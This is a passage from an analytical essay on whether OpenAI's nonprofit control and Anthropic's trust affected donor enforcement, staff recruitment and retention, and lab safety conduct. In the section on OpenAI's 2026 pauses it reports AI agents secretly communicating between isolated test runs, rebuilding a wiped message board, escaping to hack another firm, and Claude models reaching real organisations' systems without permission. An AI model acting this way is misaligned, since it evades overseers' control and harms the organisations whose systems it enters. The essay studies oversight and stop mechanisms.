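The evidence on what OpenAI had promised was mixed. In 2017, Altman reassured Musk about the nonprofit. Less than two months later, Brockman wrote in his journal that he could not say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In March 2018, Kevin Scott, a Microsoft executive, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, since he could not imagine they had meant to fund a closed, for-profit venture.

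Altman sent Musk a draft of the for-profit's terms in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither. After the news came out, Musk asked Altman only to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent for another eighteen months.

Those details mattered because a claim for breach of a charitable trust must be filed within three years. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. In May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, along with a related claim against Microsoft. So no court decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

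Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. An appeal would be hard to win because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

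The time limit for suing makes it hard for donors to protect a lab's governance structure, because such structures tend to weaken gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024, when the first full plan to end nonprofit control appeared, the time limit had passed. Safety-motivated donors would need to object at the first step, when the harm is hardest to prove and they may still be on friendly terms with the lab.

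### Who else could sue

A donor can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator. Musk also tried this, but California's attorney general refused in April 2025, saying that his case did not serve the public interest and that he seemed to want the charity's assets for himself (MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025)). The suspicion was natural, since he had recently led a bid to buy the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit and owned a competing lab.

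The attorney general is in a much stronger position than a donor. Because the office supervises the whole charity, it doesn't have to prove that a particular gift came with a promise. It can demand documents, and California law gives it ten years to bring a case, whereas Musk had three. Under the 2025 settlement, it also meets senior OpenAI staff every quarter and can take disputes to a court in San Francisco.

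But an attorney general has other priorities and limited staff, and must answer to voters. The first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. A donor worried about a catastrophe can ask the office to act but cannot force it to.

Shareholders can enforce a different duty, the directors' duty to balance a PBC's interests. To sue, they need 2% of the shares, which was worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, roughly 450 times everything Musk gave. After a listing, $2 million of stock would be enough. Most shareholders with that much stock would want higher profits, though, and the directors have to ignore that wish on safety questions. The Foundation holds well over 2%, but it would mostly be suing its own directors.

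Open Philanthropy would have been in a worse position than Musk if it had tried to enforce its grant. It had announced a partnership, a board seat and its hopes for the grant, but no condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, and its last payment was due years before the restructuring. It had a vote on OpenAI's board only while Karnofsky held its seat. After he left, only two state officials, neither chosen by a funder, had a practical way to defend the nonprofit's control from outside OpenAI.

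Anthropic's trust lacks even that protection. It is a purpose trust attached to a business that was never a charity, so an attorney general would have no charitable assets to defend if the founders and employees decided to weaken the trust.

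## Whether the terms helped labs recruit and keep staff

OpenAI's board backed down in 2023 because the company was worth little without its researchers. Labs compete hard for researchers, and nonprofit control or a safety trust might persuade some to join, or to accept less money. There is plenty of evidence about why people choose one lab over another, but little of it separates the effect of a lab's legal structure from the effect of its mission.

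### What OpenAI's founders told recruits

OpenAI's founders wrote constantly about hiring in the lab's first year. OpenAI (2024) published some of their emails to answer Musk's lawsuit, and others came out in the case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the two sets. The emails are candid, but they aren't a fair sample, because both sides chose material for a legal fight.

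Three days before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The draft in his email said that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, "but we believe the goal and the structure are right", and expressed hope that this mattered most to the best people in the field. The founders expected the nonprofit structure to help them hire, though they mentioned it together with the goal.

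In November, Altman also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule, though he did not say that any recruit had asked for it.

Sutskever's best-known remark about hiring concerns openness rather than the funders' terms. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research freely could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, Fortune (2024) reported.

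This exchange shows the founders using a principle to recruit while expecting to relax it. They did not keep that expectation entirely secret. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling Wired magazine that OpenAI might later hold back a potentially dangerous technology. But a lab can change its publishing policy without changing its charter, so the exchange is not evidence of whether researchers cared who controlled OpenAI.

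On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. He told Musk that the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he still wanted to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that they felt great and said DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

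That was still well below the market rate for the best people. In February 2016 Brockman was offering new hires a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000. One candidate, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Musk advised going higher. OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, which the New York Times reported on two years later, listed pay of more than $1.9 million for Sutskever and more than $800,000 for Ian Goodfellow, whom it had hired from Google. The mission may have led these researchers to consider a new lab with no products, but OpenAI still paid them a lot.

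In a January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed trying to remain a nonprofit as the first step to keeping it. He also wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp". This was partly because a nonprofit has no shares to give its staff. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company a year later, it could offer staff a stake, and it listed attracting and keeping talent among its reasons for needing billions of dollars. The founders had evidently concluded that offering equity would help hiring more than remaining a pure nonprofit would.

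The nonprofit form may have appealed more to a donor. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who was passing messages between Musk and the other founders, told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit and had potentially offered OpenAI more money if it stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. A firm offer would have been a clear case of a safety-motivated funder paying for the legal form.

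### Who stays and who leaves

The most widely quoted figures on staff come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It calculated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that followed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki counted how many people arrived for each one who left.

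| Company | Unusual terms in 2023 and 2024 | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety trust, PBC status | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | None | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control, profit cap | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta (whole company for retention) | None | 64% | 3 (2025) |

In SignalFire's data, DeepMind kept staff about as well as Anthropic did, without a trust or any other special term. The two-point gap between them means very little, because if each percentage came from 200 hires, two labs equally good at keeping people would show a gap at least that large more often than not. Semafor cautioned in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too young for their retention to be assessed easily. Among larger employers,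 SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) listed Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, all conventional companies, as the leaders in keeping engineers.

OpenAI's retention is harder to explain by its structure. It had a nonprofit in charge and a cap on profits, yet it lost a third of its recruits within two years. Perhaps the structure was visibly failing at the time, which gave people who had joined because of it a reason to leave. That would explain OpenAI's low retention but not DeepMind's high retention.

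SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Part of this comes from the labs' difference in size. If a lab with 3,000 staff and a lab with 500 each lose 1% of their people to the other in a year, thirty people move one way and five the other, a ratio of six to one without any overall preference for either lab. SignalFire acknowledged that some of the flow was to be expected when a fashionable startup hires from a larger, older lab. It credited the rest to Anthropic's culture, the freedom it gives researchers and the popularity of its model Claude among developers, and did not mention the trust.

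Zeki's ratios of hires to departures have a similar problem, because they combine growth with retention. If two labs each lose 10 of their 100 researchers in a year, but one hires 220 people and the other hires 20, their ratios will be 22 and 2. Growth doesn't explain all of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, though. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. So Anthropic does seem to have kept its researchers better than OpenAI, even though OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power than Anthropic's trust.

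DeepMind's decline is more informative because its legal structure barely changed over the same period. It had about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about 2 by the third quarter of 2026, though the first figure may be too high because Google merged another research group into DeepMind that spring. DeepMind had already lost its bid for independence in 2021, so the lack of special terms did not stop it from attracting people in 2023 and can't by itself explain the later decline.

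Five current and former employees told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish. In the previous year, a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which has no safety trust and no reputation for caution.

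### Pay, shares and colleagues

Shares in a fast-growing lab can keep people in their jobs whatever its mission. Suppose a researcher receives $400,000 of stock, a quarter of which becomes hers each year. If the share price rises tenfold, she gives up $2 million by leaving after two years. A rival would have to offer her more than that, so the faster a lab grows, the more it costs to poach its staff. Anthropic's valuation rose enormously while it kept so many people.

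Noncompete agreements can also raise a lab's retention by keeping staff who would rather leave. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompetes to keep researchers. English courts, unlike California's, will enforce a reasonable noncompete, so some of DeepMind's London staff may have stayed because they couldn't easily join a competitor. Without noncompetes, Anthropic's retention advantage over DeepMind might have been larger than two points.

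The best evidence that Anthropic's staff wanted something besides money comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was making very large offers to researchers at rival labs. Dario Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented people whom Meta hadn't approached. He said employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. But he had an interest in saying so, and some who stayed may have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more than Meta's offer.

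Researchers also want to work with other good researchers. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, two of his colleagues soon followed. A small early advantage in reputation can grow this way long after its original cause stops mattering. If the trust persuaded even a handful of respected people to join in 2021, it may have had a large effect on later hiring. That effect would now look like the ordinary appeal of talented colleagues.

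### Experiments on purpose and pay

Field experiments avoid many of these problems because the researchers randomly choose who hears about an employer's good works. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up their own firm and recruited from more than 1,100 job seekers. Describing the work as socially oriented brought in 25% more applicants, about the same effect as a 36% wage increase. The people it attracted were also more productive.

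Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether workers would accept less money after reading about an employer's social responsibility. In the first of two experiments, 434 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, named the lowest payment they would take for a one-minute task. Those who had first read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest. The difference was only marginally significant, but it was much larger among workers with perfect ratings. Without the message, these workers wanted about 7 cents more than others, and the message removed most of that premium.

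In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real startup. Those who read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. A few very high bids explain part of this gap. When Burbano left out the extreme bids and allowed for differences between the workers, the message lowered bids by about $30.

The startup's message said that the company sought to have a positive effect on the community and the environment and hoped applicants shared these goals, but it promised nothing. If AI researchers responded in the same way, a lab could get the same benefit from a well-written mission statement without giving trustees any power. That would be evidence against the theory that people are persuaded by commitments that require a company to give something up.

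But a binding term may matter more at an AI lab than it did in these experiments. A freelancer bidding for a $100 job has little reason to investigate the employer, while a researcher choosing where to spend the next five years can read the charter, ask former employees and consult a lawyer. The percentages don't apply to AI labs either. A 12% cut on a 16-cent task is two cents, whereas the Facebook engineer whom OpenAI approached in 2016 was considering a cut of about $500,000 a year. And someone who joins a successful lab for its mission may end up richer than if they had chosen a job for the pay, so it is hard to tell whether they gave up anything.

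In Burbano's surveys, workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat its own staff well asked for less money. That belief was a better predictor of the pay they asked for than whether the programme made them feel good. An AI researcher might likewise value a trust as a sign that managers keep their promises about computing time or shares. The trust would then help with hiring even among people who don't worry about dangerous AI, and those people would have little reason to defend it.

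A sense of purpose can also make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni report an experiment with more than 3,000 workers, in which 20% more workers shirked their main duty when the firm emphasised its social responsibility. They think being part of something good made workers feel freer to misbehave elsewhere. The jobs were simple, so the result may not apply to research labs. But it would be a serious problem if staff checked a lab's models less carefully because they believed it was the safe lab.

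### When staff object

Employees who came for the mission might protect it better than a board could, because they know what the lab is doing and would be expensive to replace. OpenAI's managers took their staff's views seriously in January 2018, when they were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of cryptocurrency tokens to raise money. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. He planned to consult all the staff because he thought it important to win their support. OpenAI dropped the idea within weeks, but the safety team's concerns were not the only pressure against it. Musk had also turned against the offering because he thought it would destroy the lab's credibility.

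Google's staff had a clearer success that year. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published its weapons pledge, which it dropped in 2025. Google was a listed company controlled by its founders, with no trust. Its employees could still put pressure on managers, but without a trust they had no way to make the pledge last.

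Shares give employees a reason to keep quiet. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they had been slow to object to his demand for control because they had let the prospect of a financial return guide them and "thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" Ordinary engineers are unlikely to find it easier to speak up than these two co-founders, who believed that the fate of the world might depend on the outcome. The coming share sale may have swayed many of the OpenAI staff who backed Altman in 2023.

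OpenAI used equity to silence people more directly. Until May 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they broke an exit agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the policy after Vox reported on it. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the labs in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to stop enforcing such agreements and let staff raise concerns in public. Most of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, which had the more unusual structure. They might have been more willing to speak because they had joined for its mission, or they might have had more to complain about.

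Several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had left that spring, including Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and then joined Anthropic. Such a resignation warns the public and strengthens a more careful rival, but it also leaves fewer critics inside the lab. If 20 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried and half of those leave each year, only five worried researchers remain after two years, and managers will face less opposition to their next decision. Some former employees kept up the pressure from outside by joining the 2025 campaign for nonprofit control, but they depended on state officials to act on what they said.

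Anthropic has had a smaller version of the same problem. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September 2026 over the risks of AI and left the industry. The lab's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), and kept the job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates dissent. Nobody has shown that the resignation changed any of Anthropic's plans. Seven weeks later, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that concern about catastrophic risks existed even "within our organization", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

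Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out that the stock market listing could let employees sell shares they had earned. Employees who sell can then afford to resign or speak up, but those who keep most of their shares can see from the daily share price how much a delayed product might cost them.

Staff may also become easier to replace. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A lab that could keep working with a tenth of its researchers would have much less to fear from a walkout than OpenAI did in 2023, whichever side the researchers took.

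### Separating the structure from the reputation

Anthropic presents its mission and structure together on the cover of its prospectus, where it calls its legal form consistent with its commitment to safety and then describes the trust and the voting shares it will give employees. A recruit who finds this reassuring could not easily say whether the mission or the structure was the reason.

The trust agreement was private until October 2026, so for most of the company's history recruits can't have been responding to its details. Until then, they knew that a trust existed and roughly what it was for, but not how binding it was. Most job applicants probably don't check a lab's legal structure anyway, since even OpenAI's lawyers seem to have missed that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation.

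A lab could settle much of this with an experiment. Its recruiters, who write to thousands of people, could describe the mission in every message but mention the trust in a randomly chosen half. If one in five candidates normally replies, about 1,100 people in each group would give the lab a good chance of detecting a rise to one in four. The lab could then see whether the extra candidates accepted offers, took lower pay and stayed. If the trust is what attracts candidates, safety researchers should respond more strongly than, say, sales staff.

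Changes in the rules offer a rougher test. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, five months after saying it would not. If candidates cared about nonprofit control, more of those with offers from both OpenAI and a rival should have chosen OpenAI in the following weeks. The removal of the profit cap that October is a less useful test, because it also made employees' shares more valuable. SignalFire has since put Anthropic's rate of accepted offers at 95%, but determining whether candidates accepted because of the trust would require the rates before and after a change in the trust's powers, along with the pay in each offer.

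The easiest way to test whether the terms helped with recruitment would be to ask new employees, in their first week, who elects the board and who can overrule the trust. Employees who don't know probably didn't join because of those terms.

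## Whether labs with these terms acted more safely

A funder who paid for safety needed the terms to change what the labs did, whatever effect they had on hiring. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual limits on who controls them, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not. Comparing how safely the two groups have acted can prove very little, because there are only five labs.

### Why the labs are hard to compare

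If the terms made no difference, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have a one in ten chance of taking the top two places in a safety ranking of the five labs by luck, because there are ten ways to choose two labs out of five.

A bigger problem is that founders who worry about AI are more likely both to set up a trust and to hold back a risky model, so the two would go together even if the trust did nothing. In a hypothetical group of ten labs, five have careful founders. Four of those five labs adopt a trust, and so does one of the other five. Careful founders delay 80% of risky releases and the others delay 20%, with or without a trust. The labs with trusts would then delay 68% of their risky releases and the labs without them 32%, even though the trusts had no effect.

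Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faced a similar difficulty when comparing six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the labs' voluntary commitments. Oversight looked weaker where the AI was more capable, but the institutions overseeing the most capable systems may have been weaker for unrelated reasons. Rost could not separate the two explanations with six cases, and so offered the pattern only as a hypothesis.

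DeepMind is the most useful comparison. Its founders worried about AI early, as Anthropic's did, but they failed to win the independence they wanted from Google. If the terms matter a lot, DeepMind should be clearly less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic. The test is rough because Google can also pay for DeepMind's research out of its other profits.

### Two sets of ratings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median company scored 18%.

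The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. They weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. No company did better than a C+. (Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, co-founded the institute, but he was not one of the graders.)

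The table's fourth column averages the three areas of the SaferAI score other than governance. The last column is the institute's count of papers from 2023 to May 2026 on reducing extreme risks from AI.

| Lab | Unusual limits on control | SaferAI score | Without governance | Index score (out of 4.3) | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust | 34% | 29% | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | 33% | 33% | 2.28 | 28 |
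| Google DeepMind | None | 20% | 23% | 2.01 | 40 |
| Meta | None | 21% | 23% | 1.32 | 9 |
| xAI | None | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | 0 |

Both ratings include the terms themselves in their scores, so using the ratings to show that the terms make labs safer is partly circular. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for its trust, an oversight body outside its board, and OpenAI 90% for its board's safety committee. Without the governance area, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, and Anthropic's lead over DeepMind falls from 14 points to 6.

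Dropping the whole governance area overcorrects, because it also covers measures any company could take, such as protecting staff who report problems. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with no trust or controlling nonprofit, scored 38% for governance, ahead of OpenAI's 35%. However, SaferAI had helped write G42's policy.

One of the index's four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. The graders received a long paragraph on Anthropic's trust, based on the company's own announcements, and a single line describing DeepMind as a for-profit company that is part of Google. With the published letter grades converted to numbers, leaving out governance cuts Anthropic's lead over DeepMind by about a quarter. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is small either way.

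Anthropic still comes first in the index after this correction. But the largest gap among the five is between DeepMind and Meta, and the terms can't explain it because neither company has them. The founders' attitudes fit the order better, since people who worried early about advanced AI started all of the top three labs. Musk is an exception, because he also worried early but his company xAI came last. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of tests, although it had committed to share its results.

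The labs with unusual terms were no better at keeping pledges to pause. By the institute's account, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. DeepMind wrote in its first safety framework that it "would" put work on hold, later wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and then removed the pledge. Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to continue with protections. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

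Two labs with the terms and two without them moved in the same direction, which suggests that competition mattered more than the terms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the grading panel, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

New laws also make the labs' policies more similar. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union that apply regardless of who controls a lab. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, which encourages labs to keep their promises but also to promise less.

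### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Ratings are weak evidence of who made a lab careful, so it helps to look at decisions that cost the lab money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, led by Sutskever and Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of its total capacity after one year and 2% after two.

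People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said OpenAI had not kept even this promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough for its research. OpenAI then broke up the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, estimated in August that about half of the 30 or so people working on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence had gone.

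This promise should have been easy for a safety-minded board to enforce. OpenAI had promised a definite quantity, so directors needed no technical training to ask whether the team had received it. Sutskever was both a director and one of the team's leaders when OpenAI made the promise, so the board could hear about any shortfall from him. Yet there is no public sign that the board tried to enforce the promise before or after it dismissed Altman. Sutskever lost his seat in the settlement that brought Altman back, which left the team without a leader on the board.

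OpenAI announced its safety committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike publicly criticised the company. The departures that spring may have contributed to the committee's creation. The committee played no part in the computing promise, and it was formed too late to keep the people who had left.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped important work twice in 2026, the first time after the escapes that led to the Hugging Face hack. Between May and July, the AI agents involved had communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. When OpenAI wiped the message board they had been using, they built another within days of the tests restarting. These details come from a UN-mandated scientific panel, as summarised by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

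In August OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many jobs remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and that it prioritized safety research. Under the new rules, monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run.

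OpenAI paused a second time within weeks, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

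There is no public sign that the nonprofit's safety committee ordered either pause. The committee was better equipped by August than in the spring because Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation announced, had joined it. He may have argued for the pauses in private.

But an ordinary company would also have had strong reasons to stop after its software broke into another firm's systems, including lawsuits, angry customers and the risk of a repeat. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that nonprofit control made OpenAI more careful. Kolter testified earlier in the year that the nonprofit's own committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. This is better evidence because the requests came from the nonprofit's side.

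Even the engineers who saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The August rules make employees responsible for stopping a run within the hour, and a board can at most insist on such rules beforehand and check that staff follow them.

Anthropic's trust did not prevent similar failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained access to real organisations' systems without permission.

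### How Anthropic loosened its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

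Anthropic had revised the policy four times by February 2026. In May 2025 it narrowed the protection the policy required against theft by insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at the stricter level. The 2025 policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

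Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, went much further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic would instead take their conduct into account when considering a pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stresses that the risks to society depend on what many developers do. A careful lab that pauses alone may only let less careful labs get ahead.

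That argument may be right, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. The company could answer that at the time it still hoped rivals and governments would adopt similar rules. Keeping the promise had also become much more expensive, since by 2026 a pause would have interrupted a very large business.

One of the index's graders thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The panel still judged Anthropic's policy the most detailed of any company's, partly because it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The SaferAI score of 34% was for the version of the policy that Anthropic replaced.

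Stelling and colleagues report that under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the board approved revisions and the company consulted the trust's trustees. The trustees should have heard about version 3.0 in advance, but their advice is not public. They had not yet gained their majority on the board, which came in April. Whether they objected or agreed, perhaps with good reason, the trust did not hold Anthropic to its strongest safety promise.

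### The Pentagon's demand and the Mythos model

In the same week, Anthropic gave up a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million rather than allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department had wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions. Many people concerned about AI admired Anthropic's decision, but the department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately, and Altman said it included similar limits.

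Amodei announced the refusal and defended it in public. There is no public sign that the trustees pressed for it or that anyone asked for their approval. The trust may have reassured the directors, since unhappy investors could not easily replace the whole board. But founders who controlled an ordinary company could have refused too. Google, which had no such trust, gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its staff protested.

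The refusal also left a good deal of military use in place, and a ban on two uses does little to help a company find out about the others. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he didn't know, and that such a use would not have broken the company's rules because a human made the final decision.

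Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model that spring was closer to what the trust's designers had in mind. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human guidance, and Anthropic held it back from the public for months. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

The trustees probably saw some of the evidence, since the 2025 policy entitled them to reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. Nobody outside the company knows whether they argued for the delay or only read about it. Managers also had commercial reasons for caution, because an attack using Mythos could have ruined the company's reputation. The US Commerce Department's role is much clearer, because within days of Fable 5's release it ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security.

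### DeepMind without its independence

DeepMind's safety programme continued after its founders' talks with Google failed in 2021. DeepMind published 40 of the safety papers in the institute's count, more than OpenAI, and in the first five months of 2026 it published seven to Anthropic's eight. It has set out a detailed technical plan for preventing misuse and for catching models that pursue the wrong goals, and it offers between $5 million and $15 million a year to outside safety researchers. A count of papers doesn't account for their quality or the size of the lab, but DeepMind is clearly still interested in safety.

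This favours the view that a lab's caution comes mostly from its founders. But research is also the kind of safety work that a parent company can most easily tolerate. A paper on how to read a model's internal workings doesn't delay a product, and may help to improve one. The terms DeepMind's founders wanted would have mattered most when safety conflicted with Google's profits.

DeepMind scored 12% for governance in the SaferAI study, the lowest of the five labs, mainly because its published framework has so little detail about who makes decisions. The index's graders could not tell which DeepMind body could halt a release without its executives' agreement. OpenAI's safety committee has that power. But as far as outsiders can tell, DeepMind and the two labs with unusual terms differ more in who would have authority in a crisis than in what they have done so far.

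### Who can stop a lab

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every lab to say publicly who can stop the training or release of a system, not just who can recommend stopping it. They call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact", and they want each lab's answer to include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation.

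OpenAI's safety committee comes closer to this standard than Anthropic's trust does. The committee has a named chair and a power with a known date, and it has formally requested a delay twice, though no outsider observed the requests. Anthropic's trustees are also named, but they can't halt a release themselves and, as far as outsiders can tell, haven't replaced a director to get one halted. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties include approving decisions to train or release models, but the officer is an employee, so this is management checking itself.

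In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. The evaluators will still only be able to warn and publish. Both commitments came from chief executives, so a board that wanted them to last would have to write them into something harder to change.

Company law adds little pressure to hold back dangerous models. Experts think Anthropic's stock market filing leaves the company wide discretion in judging what benefits the public. Its directors could defend withholding a dangerous model on the grounds that it might kill people, or releasing it on the grounds that a careful lab has to stay at the front to have any influence. A court would probably accept either argument, so a public benefit duty rarely settles the most important decisions.

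*Who Can Say No?* proposes publication as the first step because a lab can do it alone, without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. A lab could abuse publication by counting trivial delays as stops. Publication also gives nobody new powers, and the paper acknowledges that contracts and laws would have to follow.

### Harms that never happened

Defenders of the trust and the nonprofit can reply that oversight mostly works in ways outsiders can't see, because managers change their plans before anyone has to intervene. The company then has good reasons not to explain the changes, since doing so might help attackers or rivals.

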